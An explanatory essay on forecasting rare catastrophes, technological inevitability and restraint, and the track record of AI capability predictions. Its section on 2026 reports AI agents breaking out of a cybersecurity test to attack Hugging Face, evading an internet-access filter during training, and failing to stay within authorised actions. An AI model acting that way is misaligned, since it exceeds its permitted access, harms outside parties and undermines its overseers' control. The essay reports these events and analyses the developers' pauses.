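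In 1921 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya showed how much can depend on the rate at which chances shrink. A walker on an endless grid of streets who chooses one of the four directions at random at every corner is certain to return to the starting point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid, with six directions to choose from, the chance of ever returning is only about 34 per cent, although the walk never ends and a way back always exists. The chance of being at the start after n steps (n must be even) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n on the flat grid and to 1/n^1.5 in three dimensions. Return is certain only on the flat grid because the chances there shrink slowly enough to add up to infinity, while those in three dimensions have a finite sum.

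The walker's successive positions are not independent, so the second lemma does not apply, but we can prove the result by counting visits. Let F be the chance that the walker ever returns to the start. The walk starts afresh after each return, so the expected number of visits to the start, including the initial one, is 1 + F + F² + …, which equals 1/(1 − F). In three dimensions this number is about 1.516, so F is 1 − 1/1.516, or about 0.34. On the flat grid it is infinite, which is possible only if F is 1. Even so, about one walker in five on the flat grid has still not returned after a million steps.

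### One cause behind many attempts

Attempts at misuse are rarely independent, because many of them face the same obstacle. Suppose that every copy of an AI model runs behind the same filter, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that the filter stops every attempt to get help with a weapon. If the filter can be beaten, each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The overall chance that any single attempt succeeds is therefore 5 per cent. If a hundred attempts each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 99.4 per cent. The true probability is about 50 per cent, and even a million attempts would not raise it meaningfully, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the filter stops them all.

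If s is the probability that the shared safeguard stops every attempt, and p is now the chance that any one attempt succeeds when it doesn't, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). This never exceeds 1 − s.

The shared filter also makes the bad outcome worse. On average, five of the hundred attempts succeed whether or not they are independent, but independent attempts usually produce about five successes, while the shared filter allows either none or about ten. A forecaster who looks only at the chance of a first success will therefore underestimate how many may follow it. The 50 per cent limit also applies only while the same filter is in use. If a developer introduces a new filter every year, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping every attempt, the chance that all of the first ten do so is about one in a thousand.

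Events can also change the odds of later ones. The Strategist objects to comparing nuclear war with tossing a coin, because human interactions are more like loaded dice. It argues that war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of war would take about 40 years to reach one in three, so on Kennedy's estimate much of the nuclear age's risk fell within a few weeks.

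This is a good objection to the coin analogy, but the long-run problem remains. If the hazard falls for a few years after each scare and then creeps back to 1 per cent, the hazards still add up to infinity. One event can also make another more likely. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would increase the risk of one between the United States and either Russia or China.

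### What quiet years can show

All these calculations use a known value of p. Nobody knows p for nuclear war or AI disasters, and part of the evidence about it is that the event has not happened yet.

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, and counts 66 years without a nuclear war. If the annual risk were a constant 1 per cent, the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would be 52 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year the chance would be 94 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would be about 3 per cent. The record therefore makes an annual risk of 5 per cent hard to believe, but it does little to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

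If nuclear attacks come at random with an average wait of μ years, the chance of a gap longer than 70 years is e^(−70/μ). This chance is 2.5 per cent when μ is 19 and 97.5 per cent when μ is 2,765, so 70 years without an attack give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 2,765 years for the average wait. The chance of an attack in the next ten years is 41 per cent if the average wait is 19 years and 0.4 per cent if it is 2,765. Even this wide interval assumes a constant rate, and one case, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, is too few to tell whether the rate is constant.

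Another approach starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each value of p was before the evidence came in. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance of n quiet years in a row, averaged over all these values, is 1/(n + 1), the area under the curve (1 − p)ⁿ. After n quiet years, the chance of m more is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 66 quiet years, the chance of another 66 is 67/133, or about 50 per cent. The chance of a war in the next year is 1/68, or 1.5 per cent. That chance falls with every further year of peace, but slowly enough that the yearly chances add up to infinity, so this prior still makes a war certain eventually.

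That certainty comes from the uniform prior, which gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. Suppose a forecaster gives that possibility 10 per cent and spreads the remaining 90 per cent evenly over the other values. The probability that the event eventually happens then starts at 90 per cent. After 66 quiet years, the weight on zero has grown to 88 per cent and the probability of the event has dropped to 12 per cent. The drop is so large partly because the uniform part of the prior gives a yearly hazard of 80 per cent as much weight as one of 1 per cent, which makes so many quiet years very unlikely. Hardly anybody believes that the hazard of nuclear war is exactly zero while the weapons exist. But some weight on zero is reasonable for an AI capability that may turn out to be impossible, and a forecaster who leaves it out has assumed that the event is inevitable before looking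 at the evidence.

Near misses provide information that a count of quiet years leaves out. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. When the coin lands on tails, it matters whether it first teetered on its edge. His engineering example is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Before then, the fleet had suffered tyre failures at ten to a hundred times the rate of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these first two steps would have had a warning long before the crash. AI testers get the same kind of evidence from unfinished attacks, such as the early runs on The Last Ones.

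From such near misses, Hellman estimates that the risk of a nuclear war is on the order of 1 per cent a year, which makes it more likely than not that one will happen within the lifetime of a child born today. Some of his inputs are guesses. During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo armed, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman puts the chance that the torpedo would have been used at around 25 per cent, since one of the two men wanted to use it. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, and its estimate is similar, at about 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war. For a war between the United States and Russia, it gives 0.38 per cent. If these annual risks stayed constant for a century, the chance of any nuclear war would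 be 67 per cent and the chance of one between the United States and Russia would be 32 per cent, so a forecaster has to specify which war an estimate covers.

### Snow's certainty

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. He said scientists know this "with the certainty of statistical truth". The speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, argues that scientists have a duty to tell the public what they know. Snow also said scientists know that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in perhaps six years, though he did not predict that a dozen would do so.

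Snow then said that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. The Strategist credits him with the view that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". That leaves out the condition that there be no test agreement. It also refers to war, whereas Snow spoke of bombs going off, which might happen by accident.

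China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within the limit. By the end of 1970, no nuclear weapon had exploded since 1945 except in tests. The conventional explosive in American hydrogen bombs went off when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

Snow's defenders can point out that his condition was only partly met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although they continued testing underground. The treaty makes it harder to call his prediction simply false. But the arsenals kept growing after the treaty, and Snow thought that growth made an explosion certain.

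The weakness of the argument was already visible in 1960. His statistical truth is a claim about enough weapons and enough states, and it contains no date. To be 95 per cent confident of an explosion within ten years, he would have needed a hazard of about 26 per cent a year, but he gave no estimate of the hazard. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of an explosion within the decade would have been 9.6 per cent, and the quiet decade that followed was the likely result. The failure of his prediction is therefore very weak evidence that nuclear weapons are safe.

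Snow's moral argument also relied heavily on this certainty. He admitted that a test agreement involved risks, but held that a sane man who had to choose between a risk and a certain disaster would not hesitate. If the disaster had a 10 per cent chance of happening within ten years, the case for the agreement might still have been excellent, but Snow would have had to make it by comparing the two risks.

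### "Eventually" and "by a date"

Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it makes no sense without a time period. The table applies his rule to some of the hazards calculated above.

| Hazard | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1%, falling by a fifth every year | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
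| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1% every year, with a 50% chance that one lasting safeguard stops everything | 4.8% | 32% | 50% |
| Unknown, with a uniform prior and 66 quiet years behind it | 13% | 60% | 100% |

The last column is a poor guide to the first. An event whose hazard is 1 per cent divided by the year number is certain to happen eventually, but someone planning for the next decade has more reason to worry about the case with the lasting safeguard, even though that event may never happen.

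The astronomer Martin Rees offered a bet that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted in 2017, for $400. Their joint account, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), gives both sides. Rees thought that no government could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, so there was a risk that "if something can be done, someone, somewhere, will do it". He also argued that rare, extreme events account for most of the total risk, so a long decline in violence or disease is little comfort. Pinker answered that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely, and that very few people both want senseless destruction and have the skill to engineer a superbug.

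The date when Pinker accepted the bet mattered as much as these arguments. Rees first wrote about the danger in 2002. A constant hazard of 3.8 per cent a year gives an even chance of at least one such disaster in the 18 years from 2003 to 2020, but only a 14 per cent chance in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Someone who believed in that hazard should therefore no longer have taken Rees's side at even stakes by the time Pinker accepted. Rees had reason to think the hazard was rising, since he had predicted that thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe by 2020. But the hazard would have had to average about 16 per cent a year to make the last four years an even bet.

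Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts thought it had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed that the evidence was too uncertain and postponed the decision. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues for a laboratory leak, they decided in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

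Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that the original bet was too vague to settle, so he and Rees adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus that had a criterion and a deadline. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won on the agreed test. The test measured what agencies would state publicly, and most of those on the list had taken no position. Metaculus' *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab*, which was about the origin itself, resolved as "Ambiguous". Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees said that the odds had shifted towards one.

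Even a confirmed leak would have been an accident rather than misuse, though it would have won Rees the bet. If he had predicted only that such a disaster would happen eventually, no year without one could have counted against him, and Pinker could never have won.

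## Whether technologies that can be built get built

Before anyone can misuse a technology, someone has to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given a careful version of the claim that any technology that can be built will eventually be built.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" Bostrom means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, so the conjecture covers technologies that nobody yet knows how to build. It includes no date by which people will obtain these capabilities.

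The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, which makes it easier to satisfy. If governments refuse to fund one line of research, Bostrom expects developers to reach the same capability by another route, or they may return to the neglected one once better instruments and understanding mean it takes very little effort. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Each year of general progress makes the next attempt easier, so the hazard rate, the chance that a capability not yet achieved will arrive in a given year, should rise. If that rate instead fell fast enough, the capability might never arrive, even with endless effort.

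Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to obtain even with indefinitely long effort. Or developers might never build something they could build, even though research continues elsewhere. The second possibility is the one that matters to anyone who hopes to stop a dangerous technology. A reader could also accept the conjecture but deny its condition, for example by expecting research to end before it is complete. Bostrom offers a weaker version too, in which developers eventually obtain most of the important basic capabilities, and he allows that someone might find the idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

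Bostrom's conjecture covers only "important basic" capabilities, but this restriction often gets lost. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, which implies that people will eventually build even devices nobody has a use for. Bostrom's wording avoids this implication, but he gives no test of importance, so a defender could dismiss anything that stays unbuilt as unimportant. The conjecture also sets no date, which makes it even harder to refute.

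The conjecture may still be useful without a date. Bostrom points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. However, that prediction depends on the traveller's timetable, and the conjecture does not supply one.

Bostrom also separates having a capability from using it. Whether and how people use it depends on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. The order in which technologies arrive matters too, since a defence may be worth much more if it comes before the corresponding weapon than after it. Delaying a technology can therefore be valuable even to someone who believes the conjecture.

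### "Can", "will" and "ought"

The blunter saying "what can be made will be made" is known as Gabor's law, after Dennis Gabor, the physicist who won a Nobel Prize for holography. It omits Bostrom's condition and his restriction to important capabilities. An encyclopedia entry, *Dennis Gabor*, describes him as suspicious of assumptions of inevitable technological progress. He wrote popular books about the social problems that technology caused and those it could not solve. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the atomic bomb, was similarly alarmed when he wrote that "technological possibilities are irresistible to man".

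In his late-1960s essay *The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' Implies 'Ought'*, the planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan argued that people who see technology as triumphant begin to treat their ability to do something as a reason for doing it. He considered this a mistake and wanted planners to settle their goals first, then judge feasibility in light of them, which he thought would free policy from "expediency". For example, a city that first asks how its residents should get to work may decide that it has no use for flying taxis, even if they fly well.

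If Ozbekhan is right, Gabor's law describes a habit that people can change. But people who reject the idea that whatever can be built ought to be built may still believe that it will be. A laboratory director might think that nobody should build a certain machine and still expect a rival to build it. To justify that expectation, the director would have to explain why good intentions in one laboratory, or in most of them, would not be enough to prevent it.

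### Why competition could make the prediction true

Part of the explanation is the number of developers. If ten laboratories could build something, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of choosing not to, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With fifty laboratories it is about half of 1 per cent. Like the earlier calculation for attempts at misuse, this one assumes that the laboratories choose independently. A law that binds all fifty, or a danger that frightens them all, can make them all hold back.

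Falling costs increase the number of developers. If a project costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year, it will cost a little under $1 million in ten years. By then the people who can afford it will include many who had no part in any earlier agreement not to build it. Rewards for going first, such as patents, customers or a military advantage, also give each developer a reason to move before the others.

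Competition can also spread technologies through selection. The political scientist Allan Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the family of views that stress how far technology follows its own course and shapes society. A state that rejects a useful weapon or a more productive machine risks losing ground to one that adopts it. It must copy its rival or decline, and in either case the technology spreads, even if most people in both states would have preferred a world without it.

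Dafoe used the term "scope conditions" for the circumstances in which a theory of technological determinism holds, and the most prominent is scale. Engineers, managers and regulators can decide what one company builds over a few years, but competition among many rival states leaves much less room for choice over a century. Historians who study single inventions and theorists who study whole civilisations can therefore disagree about determinism and each be right about the cases they study.

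Japan's experience with guns fits this account. Japanese armies used large numbers of firearms in the sixteenth century. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and gunsmiths made far fewer guns, although historians dispute how far Japan really gave them up. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. The restraint had lasted two centuries, but Japan had no close military rival in that time.

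The mechanism therefore applies most strongly to technologies that help their owners defeat or outsell rivals. It gives little reason to expect that anyone will build a technology without such an advantage.

### Technologies that people have held back

At any given time, a technology that people have stopped for good looks the same as one they have only delayed, so the cases below require a judgement about whether the reasons for holding back are growing stronger or weaker.

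#### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a team in China announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys. The same method could probably be made to work in humans. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never supplied proof, and there is still no verified case of human cloning.

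Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the law is only one of the obstacles. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. An attempt in humans would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers, with a high risk of miscarriage and deformity. Demand is small, and a cloned child gives no company or army an advantage. Three decades without a verified human case is therefore good evidence that restraint can last when the incentive is weak, but weaker evidence that cloning will never happen. If the success rate in animals came close to that of ordinary fertility treatment, the strongest medical objection would disappear. Someone may also have already cloned a person in secret, since a cloned child would look like any other.

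Gene editing turned out differently. In 2012 researchers showed that CRISPR, a molecular tool, could cut DNA at a chosen place. By 2015 scientists saw that somebody might use it on human embryos, and the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to produce a baby this way until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

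The warning delayed the first birth by very little, if at all. One scientist with a small team was enough to break a norm that nearly all his colleagues accepted. Editing an embryo required only a cheap tool and an ordinary fertility clinic, while cloning would have required hundreds of eggs. Moral objections were strong in both cases, so the different outcomes may owe more to difficulty than to those objections.

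In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. Embryo editing did not become a routine treatment in the years that followed. Scientists and governments failed to prevent the first case, but they have at least delayed wider use. A forecast that someone will use a technology and a forecast that its use will become common therefore need separate scores.

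#### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Today there are nine, because China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have also built nuclear weapons. Five new nuclear powers since 1963 is about one every twelve or thirteen years. To reach even Kennedy's lowest figure by the end of the 1970s, a new one would have had to appear about every eighteen months.

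Several countries without nuclear weapons have had the ability to build them. Germany and Japan have had the scientists and the industry for decades. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work towards a weapon and stopped. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Most governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. American allies could rely on American weapons, and a government that wanted its own had to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count.

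Kennedy's warning was also conditional. He said at the same press conference that the number of nuclear powers would rise unless efforts to prevent this succeeded, and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. A warning may turn out to be false because it persuaded people to act. It would be unfair to score Kennedy's as a plain prediction, just as it would be unfair to ignore the condition that Snow attached to his certainty about bombs going off. But anyone who treated the possibility Kennedy described as a forecast was badly wrong.

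The case of nuclear weapons shows that a technology can exist, offer a great military advantage and still spread slowly. It does not refute Bostrom's conjecture, since the United States had already built the bomb in 1945. Whether most states have given up the bomb or only postponed it depends on what happens to the alliances and inspections that restrain them. A state that lost confidence in its protector could use skills it already has to build a bomb, so these arrangements have to be maintained continually.

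#### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They called on researchers not to create one, and on funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

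Some of the signatories had themselves worked towards mirror cells, which makes the call more credible than a demand from outsiders and removes some of the people best placed to succeed. The commercial motive is weak, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules for use as drugs without a living mirror cell. But progress in building ordinary cells from scratch would bring mirror cells closer even if nobody worked on them directly, which is how Bostrom expects neglected technologies to develop. So far the call has not prevented or delayed anything that was ready to happen, and it will be tested only when a small laboratory can afford the work.

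#### Strong incentives and no pursuit

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has collected examples of technologies that people had good reasons to pursue but did not. They include geoengineering, such as proposals to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Another example is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators stopped human trials of these vaccines in the 1970s and did not lift the ban until the 2000s.

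These are mostly delays. Britain ran a challenge trial for Covid-19 in 2021, after the pandemic had made the results more valuable. Vaccine researchers could resume their trials when the ban ended. The outcome for geoengineering is still undecided, and a hotter climate would give people more reason to pursue it. Restraint can also be a mistake. The vaccine ban delayed research on a common cause of death by some thirty years, and many people may have died as a result.

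The list shows that a strong incentive is not always enough to get a technology built promptly. It cannot provide a base rate, because AI Impacts was looking for cases of restraint. A list of famous inventions has the opposite bias, because nobody keeps a record of the machines that could have been built but were never designed. A fair count would start with all the technologies that experts considered feasible at some date and track whether each was later built.

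None of these cases shows every capable developer permanently giving up a technology that offered a large military and commercial advantage, which would be the best parallel to giving up advanced AI. Nuclear weapons come closest, but the comparison has a serious weakness because inspectors can measure a stock of plutonium, while anyone who obtains an AI model's file can copy it in hours.

### Restraint by AI developers in 2026

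Suppose the leading developer will have a new capability in January and its nearest rivals will have it in March and June. If only the leader waits a year, the capability still arrives in March, so the delay is two months. If all three wait a year, the delay is twelve months. In general, if the leader waits d months and the next developer is g months behind, the delay is the smaller of d and g. This assumes that the rivals' progress does not depend on the leader's.

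Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 follows this logic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by a company without a lead gains almost no time and gives less careful rivals more influence. The objection is that if every company waits until it has a significant lead, at most one of them can ever be in a position to pause.

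Companies nevertheless paused some training that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found similar break-ins by its own models, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training, and the company announced a broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

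At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got a new model in the series about a month later than planned.

These episodes count against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals continued, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within days of the news. But OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld it only from customers, whereas Bostrom's conjecture concerns whether anyone obtains a capability. Both companies were also responding to faults in their own systems that they hoped to correct. They did not try to prevent the technology from being built, and they achieved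 a delay of weeks.

A developer that withholds a model also has to consider open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are published. Anyone can run such a model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays the same and applies to a dangerous capability, a developer that keeps that capability private can expect an open-weight model to have it about four months later. A two-week pause would use up about a ninth of that lead.

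Four months is an average, and the gap for a particular skill could be much longer or shorter. It also measures how quickly followers catch up while the leaders keep advancing. Developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on the leaders' outputs. If the leaders stopped, followers might need much longer to take the next step on their own, and a pause would then give more time than the simple calculation suggests. This depends on whether followers would have found the same methods anyway, and the pauses of 2026 were too short to tell.

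No pause in 2026 covered every leading developer, so that year provides no direct evidence about restraint by all of them. The nuclear case suggests that such restraint would require a way to check what the others are doing and a penalty for cheating.

### Does belief in inevitability help to produce it?

Those who think restraint can only be temporary have a good argument from selection. A single defector is enough to get a technology built, the reward for defecting grows as others hold back, and the cost of building it falls over time. Even a treaty may fail to prevent defection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

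Their critics answer that people build many technologies because they expect somebody else to. The atomic bomb is the standard example. Scientists who had fled Europe urged the United States to act because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this, but work at Los Alamos continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the German threat was not real, but hardly anyone followed him.

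Dotson (2015) studies the social processes that lead citizens to regard certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and he connects these beliefs to an undemocratic style of government in which experts decide. He extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the idea popular in Silicon Valley that inventors should not need approval in advance. If people think a technology will arrive whatever they do, they have little reason to debate whether they want it, and its developers meet less opposition.

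Whether belief matters this much depends on what the developers want. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to build a risky system, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much the first laboratory values each outcome, on an invented scale. The second laboratory's values mirror the first's.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory refrains | 10 | 0 |
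| Laboratory builds | 8 | 4 |

The best outcome for both laboratories is that neither builds. Let p be the first laboratory's estimate of the chance that its rival builds. Refraining is worth 10(1 − p) on average and building is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, so refraining is better only if p is below one third. If both laboratories think the other will probably build, both will build, and each will take the result as proof that it was right. If they expect restraint instead, both will refrain, and their expectations will also be correct. A widespread belief that the technology will inevitably be built can therefore cause it to be built here.

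Suppose that building alone is worth 12 instead of 8, because the winner takes the whole market. Each laboratory then does better by building whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival more doesn't change its choice. Both build and get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if neither had built. People who regard restraint as temporary usually have this situation in mind.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about empirical questions, such as how much a developer gains from building alone and how much it fears the system itself. The answers also affect which remedies can work. If building alone is worth 8, inspections that convince each laboratory that its rival is holding back may be enough. If it is worth 12, inspections must be combined with a penalty for building. A guaranteed penalty of 5 would reduce the value of building alone to 7 and the value of building alongside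 the rival to −1, making refraining the better choice whatever the rival did.

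## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

A forecaster who believes that somebody will build a capability still has to estimate when. Researchers, philosophers and company heads have predicted when AI capabilities would arrive since the 1950s, and enough of their dates have passed to check the predictions. Some capabilities arrived decades later than predicted, and others years earlier.

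### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a question with a clear answer, a date and a probability. An example is "There is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025." "AI will transform mathematics" can't be scored because it lacks all three. The question should also specify which stage of a technology it concerns. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion among the things a technology forecast can predict.

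The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but announces p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

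Someone who argues that an event is inevitable because it is possible is in effect forecasting it at 100 per cent. If the forecast has a deadline, its Brier score is 0 when the event happens in time and 1 when it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25, so the forecaster has to be right more than three times in four to beat it.

A fair record also has to include every forecast, because people remember the spectacular ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades all its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. Even a complete record can mislead if the questions were easy. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*,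 gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, but he earned it mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against bad ones. It is therefore useful to compare forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

### Simon, Dreyfus and Hinton

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a speech he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. As Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) recounts, he announced that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create", and the two men expected extreme changes within about ten years. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by then. In 1968 the best programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks such claims. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after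 the speech.

Simon went further in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Nothing close to this existed in 1985. According to a history of the field quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016), one reason for the early optimism may have been that researchers thought finding out how people think was a minor problem that would take a few years. They had programs that could prove theorems in logic, and they assumed that the same methods would work for the rest of human thought.

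The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite mistake. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he listed kinds of behaviour that he said no program could manage, including translating ordinary language in context, recognising varied and distorted patterns, and solving open-ended problems that require insight. He argued that people do these things without following rules, so programmers could never write the rules down. He was largely right about the programs Simon had in mind, which made slow progress on everything in the list. But he treated his argument as one about computers in general, and it didn't apply to later programs, which learned to translate and recognise images from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

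In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of those learning methods, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Programs now do well at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also weigh a scan against the patient's history, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. A country that had followed Hinton's advice would have stopped training specialists its hospitals still needed. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

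Three famous mistakes can't show how often forecasts are wrong. A better source is a list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and called "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of reviewers judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" means 90 per cent and 45 of the 100 came true, the list has a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every innovation a 50 per cent chance. Coefficient Giving's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from The Year 2000* accepts Albright's method as reasonable.

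The panel's verdicts varied widely across nine fields, and predictions about computers and communications did far better than the rest. The economist John Kay, reviewing the same book, notes that nobody lights cities with artificial moons or lives in undersea colonies. Automated grocery stores were feasible, he adds, but people didn't want them. He thinks electronics was the only area where extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have underestimated what followed. The cost of computing fell steadily for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to extend, while the cost of living under the sea did not fall in a similar way.

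*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so scepticism was not generally safer. Specialists did no better in their own subject than other people. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, and Hinton's forecast was also wrong about the effects.

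### What the tournaments found

Since 2021 researchers have collected AI forecasts more systematically, usually about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks in 2021. At the time, the best model solved about 7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of questions from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. A Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Progress was slightly slower than they expected on another of the four, which measures whether a program can recognise images altered to fool it.

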